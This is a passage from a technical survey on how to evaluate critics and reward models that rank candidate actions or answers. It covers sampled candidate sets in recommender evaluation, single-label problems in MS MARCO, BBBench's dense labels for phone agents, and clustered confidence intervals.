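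C is the only system that ever puts a liked item near the top. Its reciprocal rank on the full list is ten times that of the others, but with 99 sampled items it comes last. A never does well or badly, and sampling favors this consistency. The order by reciprocal rank also changes with sample size. It is A, C, B with fewer than 50 sampled items, A, B, C with about 200, and C, A, B with about 500. Rendle finds that recall in the top ten, the share of liked items ranked there, becomes reliable only with a sample of about 5,000 of the 10,000 items.

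AUC is the exception. With one liked item, it equals 1 − p, the chance that the item beats a randomly drawn one, so a random sample estimates it without bias. Rendle also shows what happens to other measures when the test draws a single wrong item. The sampled rank is then 1 with probability 1 − p and 2 with probability p. If M(1) and M(2) are the scores that a measure gives for first and second place,

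average score = (1 − p) × M(1) + p × M(2) = M(2) + AUC × (M(1) − M(2)).

When a test ranks one right candidate against one wrong one, a measure's scores for first and second place, M(1) and M(2), are the same for every system. Any measure that scores first place higher than second will therefore put the systems in order of their AUC. Recall in the top ten scores both places equally, so it gives every system the same score. The pairs in *RewardBench* are a test of this kind. To the extent that the wrong answer is typical, accuracy on these pairs estimates AUC and can't show how often a reward model would rank the right answer first in a larger set.

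Reversals also happen with real systems. When Krichene and Rendle compared recommenders on film ratings, the worst one scored best on sampled versions of NDCG, recall and average precision. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the sampling of wrong items as one of four severe flaws common in the field's papers.

Usually, though, sampling changes only part of the order. In *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ranked eight recommenders in each of 23 categories of Amazon products by precision, the share of the top ten items that the user liked. With ten randomly drawn wrong items, the order had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the order from the full catalogue. With 100, the correlation was 0.80, and on average about two of the 28 pairs of recommenders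 were reversed.

### The same problem on a page of 31 actions

Suppose a page has 31 candidate actions, one of them right, and a critic always ranks the right one fourth. It scores the right action above 27 of the 30 wrong ones, so it is correct 90% of the time when comparing the right action with a random wrong one, but it never picks the right action from the full set.

An erratic critic ranks the right action first on half the pages and eleventh on the other half, so it picks correctly from the full set half the time but ranks the right action above a wrong one in only 83% of pairs. The table shows how often each critic would pick the right action from a set containing it and some wrong ones drawn at random without repeats.

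| Wrong actions in the set | Steady critic | Erratic critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 3 | 72% | 64% |
| 7 | 44% | 52% |
| 30 (all) | 0% | 50% |

The steady critic succeeds only if the draw misses all three wrong actions that it prefers, which has probability

(30 − m)(29 − m)(28 − m) / (30 × 29 × 28).

The steady critic would still score higher on a test with three wrong candidates, the usual number in *RewardBench 2*, but the erratic critic scores higher once there are six.

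Which critic works better depends on the policy. A recommender ranks its whole catalogue, so it should be tested on the full list, but a phone critic ranks only the actions the policy samples. The steady critic fails whenever those include one of the three buttons it ranks above the right action. It would still be the better choice if the policy always proposed the right action and three random wrong ones, but a policy's mistakes aren't random. A small test set is therefore misleading if its wrong actions are easier to reject than the policy's, even if it has the same number of them.

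### Correcting the sampled scores

Krichene and Rendle offer two corrections. The simpler one scales the sampled rank back up to the size of the full list before applying the measure:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m.

This estimate is right on average. For the steady critic and three sampled wrong actions, the average sampled rank is 1.3, which the formula converts to the true rank of 4. But individual estimates can only be 1, 11, 21 or 31, and 72% of them are 1. The critic's true reciprocal rank is 0.25. Sampling raises it to 0.86, and the correction only lowers it to 0.74. The correction doesn't change top-1 accuracy, because a sampled rank of 1 remains 1.

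The other correction assigns a new score to each possible sampled rank. It chooses these scores to minimize

the sum over all true ranks of (bias² + γ × variance),

where bias is the average error at that true rank, and γ sets how much the evaluator minds scores that vary from draw to draw. Krichene and Rendle report better results with this method, but γ needs careful tuning.

In their experiments, both corrections identified the better system more often than the raw sampled scores did. Corrected scores vary more, which makes small differences between systems harder to detect, so an evaluator should repeat the test with several draws. Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling wherever a full ranking is possible. A full ranking is usually possible on a phone page, since a critic can score 31 actions quickly. Most of the effort goes into labelling them.

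### When the full set misleads too

Krichene and Rendle treat the score on the full list as the true score. Cañamares and Castells questioned that standard at the same time, in *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2020). Scoring on the full list counts every unrated item as wrong, even though the user would love some of them, so a system loses credit for recommending those items.

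To find out which set size gives the most trustworthy order, Cañamares and Castells needed labels that didn't depend on what people had chosen to rate. Besides ordinary ratings, the Yahoo! R3 music dataset includes ratings from 5,400 users who each scored ten songs picked at random from 1,000. Cañamares and Castells ranked eight recommender configurations on the ordinary ratings, using candidate sets that included anywhere from none to all of the unrated songs, and compared each order with the one from the randomly picked songs.

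Agreement peaked between the two extremes, with 100 unrated songs per user for precision and recall in the top ten, and with 20 for NDCG. The paper explains this by counting ties between systems. With very few unrated songs, many users have fewer than ten candidates, so every system's top ten contains the same songs for them. With all unrated songs included, many systems find none of the user's known favourites and tie at zero. Agreement was highest roughly where ties were fewest. If this holds elsewhere, an evaluator without randomly picked ratings could choose the set size by counting ties. On MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings, this method suggests about 50 unrated films for NDCG and 200 for precision and recall.

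The evidence is thin. It covers eight configurations and one dataset of randomly picked ratings, and Cañamares and Castells acknowledge that the peaks may align so closely partly by chance. Their result also doesn't refute the binomial argument, because sampling still favours steady systems. But sampling also removes many good items that are wrongly counted as bad in the full list, and on this dataset that benefit seems to have outweighed the harm.

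A simulation in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2023) also supports this. It generated artificial users with fully known preferences, then hid most of those preferences from the test. Testing on the full candidate set underestimated the true quality of every algorithm, and sampled sets gave estimates closer to the true values. Part of the improvement may come from two errors cancelling out, since missing labels lower the scores and leaving out competing items raises them. Scores that are closer to the true values on average can still put two systems in the wrong order.

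Ihemelandu and Ekstrand also found that the choice of wrong items matters. People mostly rate popular items, while a uniform random draw picks mostly obscure ones, so a recommender can score well by ranking popular items highly, without using any information about the user. Drawing wrong items in proportion to their popularity reduced this advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that results from popularity-weighted draws agree less with results from the full catalogue (a correlation of 0.61 with 100 items, against 0.80 for uniform draws), but this is a flaw only if the full catalogue gives the right order.

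Phone tests can have the same two faults. A critic can reject most random screen elements because they look irrelevant, just as a recommender can reject obscure films. Tests that accept only the recorded action count a valid alternative as wrong, like an unrated song that the user would have liked. BBBench largely avoids the second fault because people labelled every listed candidate.

### One labelled passage per query

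In MS MARCO's development set, 94% of the 6,980 queries have only one labelled passage. Bing retrieved documents for each query, and software extracted ten passages from them. An assessor looked at all ten and marked one that contained an answer, or occasionally more. Assessors didn't have to find every answer or the best one. The public leaderboard uses mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its labelled passage, or zero if that passage is outside the top ten, and the leaderboard reports the average over all queries.

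RocketQA led the leaderboard in early 2021. Its developers examined highly ranked passages without labels and judged 70% of them relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested the labels more systematically, using a system that by then ranked only 30th. For 5,112 queries, its top passage differed from the labelled one, and paid crowdworkers who were shown both preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time. For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about climbing the career ladder, while the system's choice is about an instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machines.

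The judgments were noisy. When the system ranked the labelled passage first, workers preferred it to the system's second choice only 65.7% of the time. But this kind of noise pulls results toward 50%, so it can't explain a preference for the unlabelled passages.

For each of 500 queries, Arabzadeh and colleagues then pooled the originally labeled passage with the top passages from 11 high-scoring systems. Workers compared every pair in each pool, 4,210 pairs in all, at a cost of about $1,000. The passage with the most wins became the new label. The table shows how the relabeling affected some of the 16 systems they rescored.

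| System | Original labels | Place | New labels | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.401 | 1 | 0.507 | 7 |
| B | 0.395 | 2 | 0.564 | 3 |
| C | 0.388 | 3 | 0.583 | 1 |
| F | 0.370 | 6 | 0.570 | 2 |
| I | 0.354 | 9 | 0.546 | 5 |
| Perfect score on the original labels | 1 | | 0.332 | |

The last row makes the original labels look worse than they are. A typical pool had four passages, so even if all four were equally good, the original label would come first only about a quarter of the time. The original labels won 46.6% of their comparisons, so they were about as good as the passages they competed with. Many queries have several good answers, and a system scores lower on the leaderboard if it ranks one other than the labeled answer first.

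The leaderboard also has defenders. Arabzadeh and colleagues recount that earlier in 2021, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues had considered whether systems might merely be learning quirks of MS MARCO's labels. They tested this by comparing the leaderboard's top system with the best TREC entry, using TREC's pooled, graded judgments. Modern neural systems still did well, but the leaderboard's top system ranked lower than it had on the single labels. Craswell and colleagues suggested that some TREC entrants may have benefited from training on the previous year's TREC labels.

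The two positions are compatible because single labels separate strong systems from weak ones but are much less reliable for choosing among the leaders. Under the new labels, the four weakest of the 16 systems stay at the bottom, while the order near the top changes a lot. The overall Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.65. *RewardBench 2* is also less reliable for choosing among decent reward models.

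Arabzadeh and colleagues propose keeping one label per query, on the best answer known so far. Whenever a new system puts an unjudged passage first, someone compares it with the labelled passage and labels the better one. This would suit a test of best-of-N selection, though it would not give credit for an equally good second answer. *One-shot Labeling For Automatic Relevance Estimation* uses models to fill in the missing labels. The models often disagree with human assessors, yet their labels give a far more reliable ranking of search systems than the single labels do. Scattered errors over many labels can distort a ranking less than one arbitrary choice per query, as long as the errors don't favour particular systems.

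### Relabelling 9,983 web pages on four levels

Relabelling the same items on more levels shows how much information a binary label can leave out. In *PatchScout*, West and Dragut (2026) built a system that collects web pages on a theme, such as autism support programmes at US colleges. A language model acts as the critic. It reads the title and first 600 characters of each page and labels the page relevant or not. West and Dragut had the critic relabel 9,983 of these pages on four levels.

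| First label | Not relevant | On topic, no evidence | Partial evidence | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (4,457) | 4.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| Not relevant (5,526) | 75.9% | 18.8% | 3.9% | 1.4% |

About a quarter of the "relevant" web pages had no evidence for the theme, and most of these were only on topic. The share varied by theme, with 43.7% of accepted pages about four-year universities lacking even partial evidence, compared with 13.8% for autism programmes. The university figure is high partly because that theme's definition counted any page on a university's site as relevant.

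When relevant web pages are rare, a binary label can miss a large share of them even if only a small percentage of the rejected pages are relevant. West and Dragut call the rate of missed pages low because only 1.4% of the rejected ones had direct evidence. On the autism theme, the best version of the system accepted 6.1% of the pages it visited. If the relabelling rates for that theme apply to this run, accepted pages with at least partial evidence make up 5.3% of all visits, and rejected pages with partial evidence make up 4.0%. The binary label would then miss about 43% of the pages with some evidence, but almost none of those with direct evidence.

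The same model produced both sets of labels, so the exercise shows what the binary label lumps together, but not whether either set is correct. Three other models agreed with the critic's yes-or-no verdicts on 86% to 87% of 10,000 web pages. Larger models accepted fewer of the pages the critic had accepted, from 81% for the smallest to 78% for the largest, which suggests that the critic is somewhat lenient.

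West and Dragut argue that this leniency inflates every system's score without affecting comparisons, because one critic scores them all. That holds only if the systems collect similar mixtures of strong and marginal web pages. Suppose the critic accepts 80% of one system's web pages and 70% of another's, but only half of the first system's accepted pages have any evidence, compared with 70% of the second's. The first system scores higher on the binary label even though it has fewer web pages with evidence, 40% against 49%. West and Dragut report the four-level results by theme and not by system, so readers can't rule out such a reversal.

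## Where the designs agree and differ, and which to use

The tests from phone control, language models, search and recommendation differ in how many candidates they label per context, where the candidates come from and how finely they grade them.

| Test | Labelled candidates per context | Source of candidates | Labels | Measure and its chance level | Comparison with results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
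| OS-Critic Bench | 1 | a model's proposals | right or wrong | accuracy, 50% | three critics on live tasks |
| UI-Genie, single actions | 2 | recordings and an agent's mistakes | right or wrong | F1, 67% for accepting everything | its own reward model as selector |
| BBBench | about 31 | screen elements, rules, a model's mistakes | four levels | NDCG, about 47; PPA, 50% | four critics on live phone tasks |
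| Candidate sets of Fan and colleagues | 4.7 | the policy's own samples | match with a recorded action | right above wrong, 50% | selection on recorded and live tasks |
| *RewardBench* | 2 | people and language models | preferred or rejected | accuracy, 50% | several later studies, mixed results |
| *RewardBench 2* | mostly 4 | mostly language models | one right, three wrong | top choice, 25% | 113 reward models for selection, 17 for training |
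| MR²Bench, images | 8 | eight models | full order | top choice of four, 25% | none known |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 2 or 32 | language models | human votes or a program's check | accuracy on pairs, 50% | nine trained policies, judged by users |
| MS MARCO | usually 1, from 8.8 million passages | web documents | marked or unmarked | reciprocal rank, near 0 | fresh human judgments only |
| Sampled recommendation tests | 1 liked item, about 100 others | random draws from a catalogue | liked or unknown | recall in the top ten, 10% | order on the full catalogue only |

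Raw scores are hard to compare across tests because chance levels differ. GPT-5's NDCG of 84.5 on BBBench is close to Skywork's 84.1 on *RewardBench 2*, but GPT-5 covers about 71% of the range between chance and a perfect score, while Skywork covers about 79%.

All the tests with several candidates compare them within one context, but only Fan and colleagues label every action that a policy proposed for the critic to choose from.

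### More candidates, harder candidates, finer labels

BBBench has more candidates than earlier phone tests, adds plausible mistakes and grades on four levels. If a critic does worse on it than on an older test, any of these changes could be the reason. *RewardBench 2* also made several changes at once, with more answers, harder answers and new prompts.

Testing with more candidates shows how a model orders the answers within a context and is more likely to reveal when it ranks a wrong answer first. Wen and colleagues isolate the effect of adding candidates best, because their two-answer and five-answer tests use the same policy and prompts. The extra answers only slightly improved predictions of results in use. Kim and colleagues found a larger benefit when they increased the number of varied wrong answers from one to nine.

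Harder candidates prevent a critic from scoring well just by rejecting absurd ones. Wen and colleagues also isolate the effect of difficulty by varying the true ranks of the two answers to each prompt. The pairs closest in rank weren't the most informative about best-of-N results, because good and bad reward models alike will order nearly equal answers correctly about half the time.

Fan and colleagues used another design that could separate the difficulty of the candidates from how many there are. They paired the right element on a web page with either a random element or the nearest one of the same kind, such as a neighbouring button. Both versions have two candidates, so any difference in a critic's score comes from the choice of wrong element.

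With finer labels, one can compare two right actions or two wrong ones. None of these studies isolates how finer labels affect predictions of results in use. West and Dragut relabelled the same web pages on four levels and found differences that the binary label had hidden, but they didn't test whether the extra levels change which critic to choose.

The 11 scored candidates on BBBench's YouTube page allow a small test of whether using four quality levels instead of two changes how critics rank. Merging the top two levels into "right" and the bottom two into "wrong" gives 28 right/wrong pairs. BBCritic orders 100% of them correctly, GPT-5 91% and GAIA 7%. NDCG on all four levels puts the three critics in the same order, so the extra levels don't change the ranking here. They would matter for a critic that scored the channel menu above "Subscribe", since both count as right after merging.

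Anyone with BBBench's existing labels and the critics' scores could repeat this on all 591 pages. Removing candidates at random would show the effect of the number of candidates, and removing those that no policy proposes would show the effect of easy errors. Linking the changes to how well critics work in practice would require live trials with many more than four critics.

### What the labels cost

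BBBench's three annotators made at least 54,576 judgments (3 × 18,192), or about 92 per page, not counting emulator replays and the senior annotator's reviews. If they had judged only one action per page, the same number of judgments would have covered 18,192 pages, more than four times the number of screens in MobiBench.

This comparison makes single labels look better than they should, because an annotator has to understand a page before judging anything on it. Sun and colleagues report that the instructions alone average 84 words. Suppose, hypothetically, that understanding a page takes 30 seconds and each judgment takes another five. Including these times changes the comparison a great deal.

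| Labels per page | Pages for the same number of judgments | Pages for the same working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,192 | 3,105 |
| 2 | 9,096 | 2,717 |
| 4.7 | 3,871 | 2,032 |
| 8 | 2,274 | 1,553 |
| 30.78 | 591 | 591 |

Single labels then cover about five times as many pages as BBBench, not 31 times.

The dense design could also require less annotation. About 39,000 of the 54,576 judgments concerned Unrelated Errors, many of which a competent policy would never propose. One annotator could label every candidate first, and the other two could then check only those not labelled unrelated. If the first annotator's labels matched the final ones, this would take about 28,500 judgments, roughly half as many. However, a good action that the first annotator wrongly called unrelated would stay mislabelled.

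More labels per page don't help much at the boundary where the critics are weakest. If, as assumed earlier, a critic's success at ranking Suboptimal actions above Distractors varies across pages with a standard deviation of 40 points, a 95% interval of ±3 points would take

(1.96 × 40 / 3)² ≈ 683 pages

that contain both levels, which is more pages than BBBench has in total. A larger version should therefore seek out pages with valid detours.

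### Why candidates from one page are not independent

Candidates on the same page share a screen and an instruction, so a critic that misreads the screen may misjudge several of them. A critic that scores the right action too low loses many pairs through that one mistake. *LUCID* (2026), which evaluates language models' reasoning, treats the steps of one solution the same way because they share errors, which makes ordinary standard errors understate the uncertainty.

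The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states it,

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of candidates per page and ρ is the correlation between the results for two candidates from the same page. The variance of an average grows by this factor and the width of its interval by the square root. For BBBench, m is 30.78.

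| ρ | Design effect | Interval wider by a factor of | Equivalent number of independent candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18,192 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 7,309 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4,573 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 1,831 |
| 1 | 30.8 | 5.5 | 591 |

A critic with 80% accuracy on all candidates would have a margin of error of ±0.6 points if the candidates were independent, but ±1.8 points if ρ were 0.3. Sun and colleagues do not estimate ρ, so it is unknown which row applies to BBBench.

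For a given average number of pairs per page, the design effect is larger when the pairs are spread unevenly. Suppose nine pages contribute five pairs each to a PPA figure and a tenth contributes 24. The average is 6.9 pairs per page, but the formula should use the average weighted by each page's number of pairs, which is 11.6. With ρ at 0.3, this raises the design effect from 2.8 to 4.2.

BBBench's 591 pages aren't fully independent either, because they come from 102 tasks, or about 5.8 pages per task. If the correlation between pages from the same task were 0.3, intervals calculated by page would still be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

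The effect of resampling whole tasks instead of single runs can also be modest. In live tests on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, Fan and colleagues ran each of 92 tasks three times. With one of the two policies, Jev beat the Qwen3-VL-8B judge by 6.5 points. Their 95% interval, from resampling single runs, was 1.1 to 12.0. Resampling whole tasks gave 0.4 to 12.7, which is 13% wider and implies a correlation of about 0.14 between runs of the same task.

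### How to calculate the interval

Resampling whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, accounts for clustering without an estimate of ρ. For BBBench, a program would draw 102 tasks at random with replacement, keep all their pages and candidates, and recalculate NDCG and PPA. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing candidates singly would ignore the clusters and could remove a page's only Optimal action.

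A comparison of two critics should use the difference between their results on each page. GPT-5 leads BBCritic-7B by 7.1 points at the boundary between Suboptimal actions and Distractors. Assume again that 200 pages contain both levels and that each critic's results have a standard deviation of 40 points across them. If the two critics were tested on separate sets of 200 pages, the standard error of the lead would be 4.0 points, and the lead would equal 1.8 standard errors. If they were tested on the same pages and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the lead would equal 2.5 standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends such paired comparisons to more than two models, including tests with clustered questions.

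Comparing many critics produces false positives. Eleven critics make 55 pairs, and if none truly differed, a test at the 5% level would flag about three pairs as different. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons, including those a researcher might want to leave out.

These methods need enough clusters, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. BBBench has enough overall, with 102 tasks, but perhaps too few at its rarest boundary. Even 100 independent questions can be too few for the usual normal approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of this size and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They found that clustered standard errors also failed on small datasets, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead.

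The same warning applies to studies that check benchmarks against results in use, where each reward model is one observation. According to *GYROval*, a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 models gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Several of the reward model studies used fewer than 11 models.

BBBench labels every listed candidate on all 591 of its pages, so a claim about those pages alone has no sampling uncertainty. But a developer usually wants to know how a critic will do on other screens, and for this the pages are a sample. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalized accuracy and explains that the two need different methods. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item along with the accuracy of each system.

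Official guidance on reporting is still general. Executive Gov reports that a NIST draft on automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) observe in *Beyond Point Estimates* that accuracy and F1 usually appear without any measure of uncertainty. By contrast, *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of illegal behaviour by AI agents, derives 600 requests from 60 originals and publishes both ordinary and clustered intervals.

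Clustering also affects how many labels to buy per page. If understanding a page costs F and each judgment costs L, the most precise estimate of an average for a given budget comes from

labels per page = √((F/L) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With the times above, F/L is 6, and the formula gives about seven labels for a ρ of 0.1 and four for a ρ of 0.3. This rule is for estimating accuracy, and finding every wrong action that a critic might rank first still requires a full set.

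The number of pages matters most when testing for rare, destructive mistakes. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure. To show with that confidence that a critic ranks a destructive action first less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 299 independent pages that include such an action, with no failures. Labelling 30 harmless buttons on each page wouldn't reduce that number.

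### Accepting or rejecting one action

A critic that accepts or rejects proposals needs a test with many pages and one labeled action per page, preferably an action that its policy proposed. The most useful figures are the share of right proposals it accepts and the share of wrong proposals it accepts, because the benefit of a retry depends on the gap between the two.

A critic's calibration depends on the mix of right and wrong actions it scores. Suppose a critic is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the actions are right, and a developer pairs it with a policy that is right 90% of the time. If right and wrong actions otherwise look the same as in the test, an action that scores 0.5 now has a 90% chance of being right. A threshold of 0.5 would reject many actions the agent should take, even though the critic's ranking hasn't changed.

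Fan and colleagues measured calibration and ranking on the same proposals from the policy GUI-R1-3B. Jev's calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the Qwen3-VL-8B judge and 0.41 for GUI-Critic-R1. Jev also ranked the proposals best, followed by the Qwen3-VL-8B judge and then GUI-Critic-R1.

### Choosing among several actions

If the critic will be used to select among a policy's samples, the test should measure its top choice and how it orders those samples. Under the invented labelling times, labelling 4.7 proposals on each of about 2,000 pages takes as long as labelling BBBench's 591 pages. A developer who changes policies often may still prefer the dense set.

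The evidence for using the policy's own samples is mixed. Wen and colleagues built two-answer tests from the samples of four language models and compared how well each test predicted results for Llama 3 8B. The test built from Llama's samples had the lowest correlation with best-of-N results (0.644, against 0.680 to 0.703 for the others) but the highest with PPO results (0.648, against 0.527 to 0.603). Since the ten reward models differed mainly in their share of flipped labels, almost any set of answers may have exposed their faults. Phone critics differ in training data and scoring method, and a critic's results on one policy's mistakes may not show how it handles another policy's.

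A selection test should also show how much selection could improve results. For Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, Fan and colleagues report the success rates of each policy's default action, selection with Jev, and a perfect choice among the same candidates. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Policy | Default action | Selection with Jev | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
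|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.0% | 50.8% | 63.2% | 51% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 47.8% | 53.5% | 68.1% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3% | 32.5% | 38.2% | 70% |

On Fan and colleagues' six other datasets, Jev ranks the two GUI-R1 policies' candidates almost equally well, yet here it achieves a much smaller share of the possible gain for the larger policy. A single measure of a critic's ranking ability therefore isn't enough to predict how much it will help each policy.

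Fan and colleagues' agent keeps the default action unless that action's score falls below a threshold and another action scores higher by a set margin. This rule uses both the order and the level of the scores. In their tests, all 45 combinations of threshold and margin improved on the default for each of three policies.

### Training a policy

Choosing a model for training requires testing whether it ranks answers correctly and measuring how far apart its scores are, both on the policy's own answers to the prompts it will train on. The choice of prompts seems to matter more for training than for selection. As Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a larger share of the test prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well, while its predictions of best-of-N results suffered less.

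A developer can measure the spread again as the policy changes, since this needs no new labels. Short training runs with the two or three best candidates remain the safest check. BBBench can't yet replace these runs because Sun and colleagues have tested their critic only for selecting actions.

### What a ranking benchmark should report

- The score of a random order on the same data, and that of a simple rule that ignores the screen, such as one based only on the type of action.
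- Each boundary between levels separately, with the number of pages behind it. Comparisons between levels that aren't neighbours belong there too, because confusing an Optimal action with a Distractor is the costlier mistake.
- The tie rule and the share of tied pairs. A critic that ties a quarter of all pairs and orders 80% of the rest correctly has a PPA of 72.5%. So does one that never ties and orders 72.5% correctly, but the first may improve with a finer scale.
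- How the evaluators obtained the scores: the prompt, the words whose probabilities they used, whether the critic reasoned first, and what happened to missing answers. Repeated calls matter as well. Jev's probability for the same candidate differed by 0.04 on average between two calls, enough to reverse a close pair.
- Intervals from resampling pages or tasks, for each critic and for the differences between critics.
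- A comparison with results in use, including the number of critics, the policy and the uncertainty. At a success rate of 30%, one run of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks has a standard error of about four points, so it can't separate critics whose results differ by one task.
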